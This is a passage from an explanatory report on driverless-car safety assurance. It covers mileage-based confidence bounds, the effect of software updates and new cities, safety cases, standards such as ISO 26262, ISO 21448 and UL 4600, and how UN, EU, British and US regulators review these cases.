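All these calculations assume that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Strigini grants that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculations useful, because a claim that fails under ideal conditions will certainly fail under real ones.

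A driverless car changes with every software release. Waymo's cars drove their 271 million miles on a long series of software versions, most of which the company no longer uses. The cars' trouble with school buses, for example, began only after a release in August 2025, so earlier driving could not have revealed it.

The current software release never has many miles of its own. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a release used for four weeks would cover about 16 million. If nobody died in that time, the zero-failure bound would rule out only rates above 19 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the human rate. If an update made serious injuries five times as common, there would still be about a 40% chance of seeing none in those four weeks. Minor crashes are a better early warning. The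 fleet would normally have about 11 injury crashes in 16 million miles, and people would probably notice if that number doubled.

The old record is still useful, because an update leaves much of the software unchanged. A company can use it as a prior for the new version. Suppose a company has reached 95% confidence in its cars and is 90% sure that the latest update did no serious harm. Its confidence in the new version is then about 86%. By the formula for conservative inference, it needs another 108 million miles without a death to get back to 95%, which takes about 27 weeks at Waymo's pace. A company that updates its cars every month would never get back to 95% by driving alone. It would need other evidence, such as repeated tests, to be much more than 90% sure of each update.

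Software usually improves, so the trend in its past failures can be used to forecast future ones. Zhao and colleagues fitted several standard models of improving software to the 528 occasions on which Waymo's test drivers had taken control of the car. Some models proved too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but most agreed once each was corrected for its past errors. Such forecasts help a company plan its tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using them to decide whether a car is safe. The latest software change may have broken the trend, and the forecast will not reflect this until the next failure. They also consider it dangerous to treat rare takeovers as proof of safety. A company can reduce takeovers without making its cars safer, and a test driver who has come to trust the car may fail to step in.

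### In a new city

A new city can have the same effect as an update. Strigini (2012) explains in *Fault tolerance and resilience* that new patterns of use and new components can trigger bugs that were already in a system. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so Waymo's record there is almost no evidence of how its cars would drive on snow.

Crash risk differs between cities even where the roads are similar. The human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses as its benchmark is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The Austin sample was too small to draw a firm conclusion from.

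Early results from any new city cover too few miles to prove much. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of the comparison in its September 2025 notes because the cars had not driven enough there. By the following June, it reported that they had caused no serious injuries in the city, where an average driver would have been in about 1.2 serious-injury crashes. But an average driver would have had a 30% chance of no such crashes over that distance, so the Atlanta record is barely evidence that the cars are safer. In Los Angeles, the cars have had no serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles, where human drivers would have had about ten. An average driver would have roughly one chance in 20,000 of matching that, so the Los Angeles record is real evidence.

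### What an average can hide

Phil Koopman argues, according to Infobae, that overall crash figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The school-bus violations, for example, had caused no collisions by the time of the first recall, so they were not counted anywhere in Waymo's table.

A decision fault can stay hidden in crash statistics even if it injures people. A fault that occurs once in a million miles and seriously injures somebody one time in 200 would occur about 271 times over 271 million miles and cause one or two serious injuries. Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes would fall from 95% to about 92%, well within the margin of error. The cars could still be much safer than human drivers overall, because they never drive drunk or look at a phone, even if they did worse than almost any human in the situation that triggers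 the fault.

Splitting the crashes by type helps find such faults but leaves fewer crashes in each group. Waymo's cars have had nine head-on collisions that set off an airbag, against 13 expected from human drivers. With counts this small, the difference could be due to chance, even after 271 million miles. For something as specific as a police officer directing traffic by hand, there is no human rate to compare with, because nobody records how often drivers encounter this situation and respond correctly.

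## Safety cases, standards and regulators

Crash statistics can't support some claims, for example that a company's cars obey police officers' hand signals. The company has to combine other evidence, such as simulations, track tests and proofs, and explain why it supports the claim. Engineers call the result a safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose and setting.

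### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "this car yields to pedestrians". Evidence is something an outsider can inspect, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, 10,000 successful simulations are weak support for a claim about real streets until somebody shows that the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

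Large safety cases are arranged as trees. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that evidence supports the lowest claims, which in turn support the claims above them. Engineers often draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows. The diagram makes a missing piece easy to spot, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that the notation gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

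*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes unconditional claims of safety from claims that safety holds only within stated limits. Nobody could support the claim that a car is safe everywhere, so companies limit their claims to an operational design domain and a software version.

### A safety case for yielding to a pedestrian

The EU's rules for approving driverless cars, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), list events the cars must handle. When a pedestrian crosses outside a crosswalk, the listed responses are to yield, slow down and stop. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h.

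A company's main claim might therefore be that, on dry, lit streets at up to 50 km/h, this version of the software yields to any pedestrian in plain view who walks across outside a crosswalk. Four smaller claims could support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | What would answer the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software tracks the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop | Detection rates on recorded streets | The recordings contain nobody pushing a bicycle | Separate results for people with bicycles, prams and wheelchairs |
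| It predicts that the pedestrian may cross | Replays of recorded crossings | The prediction depends on a stable "pedestrian" label | Replays in which the label changes or is missing |
| The planner decides to yield when the two paths cross | Simulations and a model check | Another rule outranks yielding, such as making way for an ambulance | Tests that trigger both rules at once, repeated after every update |
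| The car can brake at 6 m/s² | Brake tests on a new car | Worn tyres or a steep descent | Tests at the legal limit of wear, or a lower figure in the planner |

The Uber car in Tempe would have failed on the prediction claim. Writing the claim down wouldn't have repaired the software, but someone would have had to look for evidence to support it, and replaying one case in which the software kept changing a jaywalker's label would probably have exposed the flaw.

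Much depends on the braking claim. When someone enters the car's lane unexpectedly, the EU rules assume that the car starts to brake after 0.1 seconds, takes another 0.3 seconds to reach full force and then slows at 6 m/s². Under these assumptions, a car travelling at 50 km/h can stop for somebody who steps out 19.6 metres ahead. If worn tyres reduce its braking to 4 m/s², it hits that person at about 29 km/h. The company could provide better evidence for the claim, program the car to drive more slowly near pedestrians, or limit the claim to cars whose tyres have a minimum tread depth.

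Several pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. If the detection and prediction tests use the same recordings, anything missing from those recordings weakens both tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against combining evidence without considering such dependence.

Unknown situations can undermine the step from the four supporting claims to the main claim, which holds only if nothing else could stop the car from yielding. For example, the car might decide to yield, ask a remote worker whether the road is clear, get a wrong answer and drive on, much as a Waymo car did beside a school bus in Austin. None of the four claims covers remote workers. Engineers can add a fifth claim about them, but they would then be assuming that five claims are enough.

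More tests of the existing claims can't justify that assumption. Better evidence is how often the car still meets situations nobody had listed. If it drives a million miles without one, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that they occur less than about three times per million miles. The bound doesn't show how dangerous the next one will be.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for harm caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. A rating of D requires the most rigorous development and testing. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct a mistake, so engineers usually have to assume the worst case for controllability.

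Under ISO 26262, it is a malfunction if a flipped bit deletes a pedestrian from the tracker's list. The standard also requires a safety case, as MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) points out. MISRA is a British-based group that publishes guidelines for vehicle software.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Uber's software created such a hazard when, as designed, it assigned no goal to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The standard sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

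| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A pedestrian at a marked crossing, which the car handles well | A van with purple stripes, which nobody has tested but the car would pass safely |
| Hazardous | A flooded road, after Waymo's car drove into one and before the permanent repair | A stopped school bus, after Waymo's August 2025 update and before anyone noticed the violations |

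Engineers test the known situations and fix the hazardous ones. They search for unknown hazards with varied simulations and road tests, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A software update can move a situation from one square to another, as happened with the school buses, so the grid describes only one version of the car.

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of products that operate without human supervision. It gives long lists of topics that a case must address or explain leaving out, including machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. It doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. It also requires companies to monitor measurements after release that would reveal a false claim in the case, and to have an independent assessor review the case. The assessor may work for the same company if suitably independent of the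 developers.

ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing and validating a complete automated driving system, from its safety goals to its monitoring on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers components built with AI, such as a learned planner. It requires engineers to specify what the training data should cover, analyse how the trained model's output could fall short, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the pedestrian example, they would need to justify the number and variety of jaywalkers in the data, but they could follow the standard and still overlook a kind of jaywalker.

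Car companies used to make their safety case by collecting the documents that each standard required. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), companies developing automated driving now also need an argument that connects those documents to safety. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a reason based on an earlier UN regulation on lane keeping. Pass-or-fail tests can check the following distance that the regulation requires, but it also forbids any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. No finite set of tests can show that a vehicle meets that requirement without an argument about the untested cases.

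### The law at the end of 2026

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026. They require audited safety management, credible tests and continuous monitoring, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. Members of the 1958 treaty, including the EU, Japan and Britain, recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which lets each country decide whether and how to adopt the rules.

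UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the UN working party behind them gave January 2027. The later date is more plausible for rules under the 1958 treaty, which gives members six months to object.

Under both treaties, the company has to present a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, says that a national approval authority reviews the safety case under the 1958 treaty, and that each country's designated assessor may review it under the 1998 treaty. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the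 draft* (2026).

The EU's approval rules already require an analysis of the decision-making process, including how the car interacts with other road users and obeys national traffic law. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, uses spot checks to decide whether the manufacturer's argument is understandable, logical and implemented in the car, then carries out its own tests. It can inspect confidential analyses at the manufacturer's premises. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety after approval.

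The EU rules also suggest a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing from driving data alone that a vehicle meets this target would take about 30 million hours without a death. Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours at an average of 25 mph.

The EU also requires a company to show that its car doesn't increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. A car with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers could therefore still fail because of how it behaves near school buses. This requirement can expose faults that an average would hide, but only in scenarios that somebody has listed.

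Most EU approvals for driverless vehicles limit each type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The transport secretary authorises vehicles, and a named company takes responsibility for how each one drives. The Act makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

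The United States has no approval stage, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked the public how the UN rules might affect American standards and innovation. It explained that a treaty member should begin adopting some or all of the rules, or state in writing why it can't.

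States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. California issues permits and can restrict them, as it did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, and the state relies largely on the companies' own statements when granting it.

| Rules | Position at the end of 2026 | Who judges the safety case | What companies must report afterwards |
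|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 1958 treaty | Adopted, expected to apply from January 2027 | The authority that grants approval | Performance on the road and significant safety events |
| EU | In force, mostly for small numbers | An approval authority or its technical service | Data on safety in service |
| Britain | Act passed, full scheme planned for 2027 | The transport secretary, who grants authorisation | Information that regulations and the authorisation require |
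| US federal | No approval before sale | No federal body | Safety defects, and crashes under a 2021 order that NHTSA relaxed in 2025 |
| California | Permits | State agencies, when they decide on permits | Collisions and other data that the permits require |
| Texas | Authorisation | The company largely vouches for itself | Information the state requests |

Reports help investigators find decision faults only if they contain enough detail. The EU rules require cars to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and requests for remote help, with the reason, position and software version. Timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, and the required data doesn't include the information the software held about nearby objects. An investigator with only that record could tell that a car had braked late but not whether its planner or its knowledge base was at fault.

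### Can anyone measure confidence in an argument?

A safety case can be logical and still leave a regulator unsure how far to believe it. Some researchers want engineers to state their confidence in each claim as a number. Two engineers may both say they are "fairly confident" when one means 70% and the other 99%. Numbers also let engineers calculate how doubts add up. If they are 95% confident in each of the four claims about the pedestrian, their confidence that all four are true may be anywhere from 80% to 95%, depending on how the possible errors are related. If the errors are independent, it is about 81%.

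The objection to expressing confidence as a number is that someone has to supply the figure, such as 95%, and it is often only an opinion. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for quantifying confidence. They showed that the methods could produce implausible results and found little evidence that any would work reliably in practice. Researchers still develop such methods, and *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) examines how well they scale.

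Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 puts more weight on searching for defeaters, reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The company should keep searching until no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. Numbers are most useful for claims such as the one about braking, where engineers can count test results, and least useful for the step where unknown situations enter, because nobody can count the situations missing from the list. Searching for defeaters helps more at that step, though it depends on the searchers' imagination.

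Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, in which they look for evidence that it is safe and overlook the rest. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed it was "safe anyway" after decades of flying.

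Supporters of safety cases reply that engineers can be just as biased without one, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to challenge. The Nimrod safety case is evidence for both views, because it failed to prevent the accident but let Haddon-Cave identify which assumptions were wrong.

### Who should check the argument

The best argument for self-certification is that manufacturers understand their software better than any authority could. A driverless car may get new software every month, and a slow approval process could delay fixes as well as new faults. Waymo also has low injury rates in the United States, which has no federal approval stage. But self-certification also applied when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise car dragged one in 2023, so Waymo's low rates may be due more to the company than to the rules.

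The argument for independent assessment is that a company under pressure to launch has reasons to accept weak evidence. An outside assessor can ask for tests the company didn't want to run and can refuse approval before anyone gets hurt, whereas a recall usually follows an incident. Cruise's failure to tell officials plainly that its car had dragged a pedestrian also shows the danger of relying on companies for facts.

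The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave also criticised. Besides independence, an assessor needs the skill to understand the planner, access to the evidence and the power to withhold approval. Even then, spot checks may miss a fault that appears only when two rules conflict after a particular update.

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's approvals, so a weak review in one country could put cars on the roads of many others. During the UN talks, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence would also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that they would apply only to authorities that grant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

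Authorities may also judge the same car differently. The UN rules require a car to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that draft guidance would let manufacturers choose how to make that comparison, with no approach presumed better. One company could use crash statistics and another a mathematical model of a driver. This flexibility suits different designs but makes their safety cases harder to compare.

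### Robots outside road law

Vehicle approval doesn't cover a robot that carries trays through a hospital. In the EU, new machinery rules due to apply from January 2027 require an outside body to assess certain self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions, but makers can assess many other machines themselves. The hospital robot's planner might not count as a safety function because its job is to plan deliveries, even though its missing precondition could lead the robot to hit a patient.

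*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes graded levels of trustworthiness for robots. Its safety case would name the robot's body, tools, tasks and model versions, and state which changes require a new assessment, such as fitting a longer arm to the hospital robot. *Assurance levels for decision making in autonomous intelligent systems and their safety*, a paper in the LAAS archive, argues that users should weigh a decision against its assumptions and uncertainty, and proposes adding a trustworthiness module to the machine.

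Assurance levels would let engineers put the most effort where a wrong decision could do the most harm. A hospital robot's choice of which ward gets lunch first needs little assurance, but its decision to drive down a corridor with an arm extended needs a great deal. The same planner makes both decisions, so engineers would have to develop the whole planner to the higher level unless a separate run-time checker prevented the dangerous decision.
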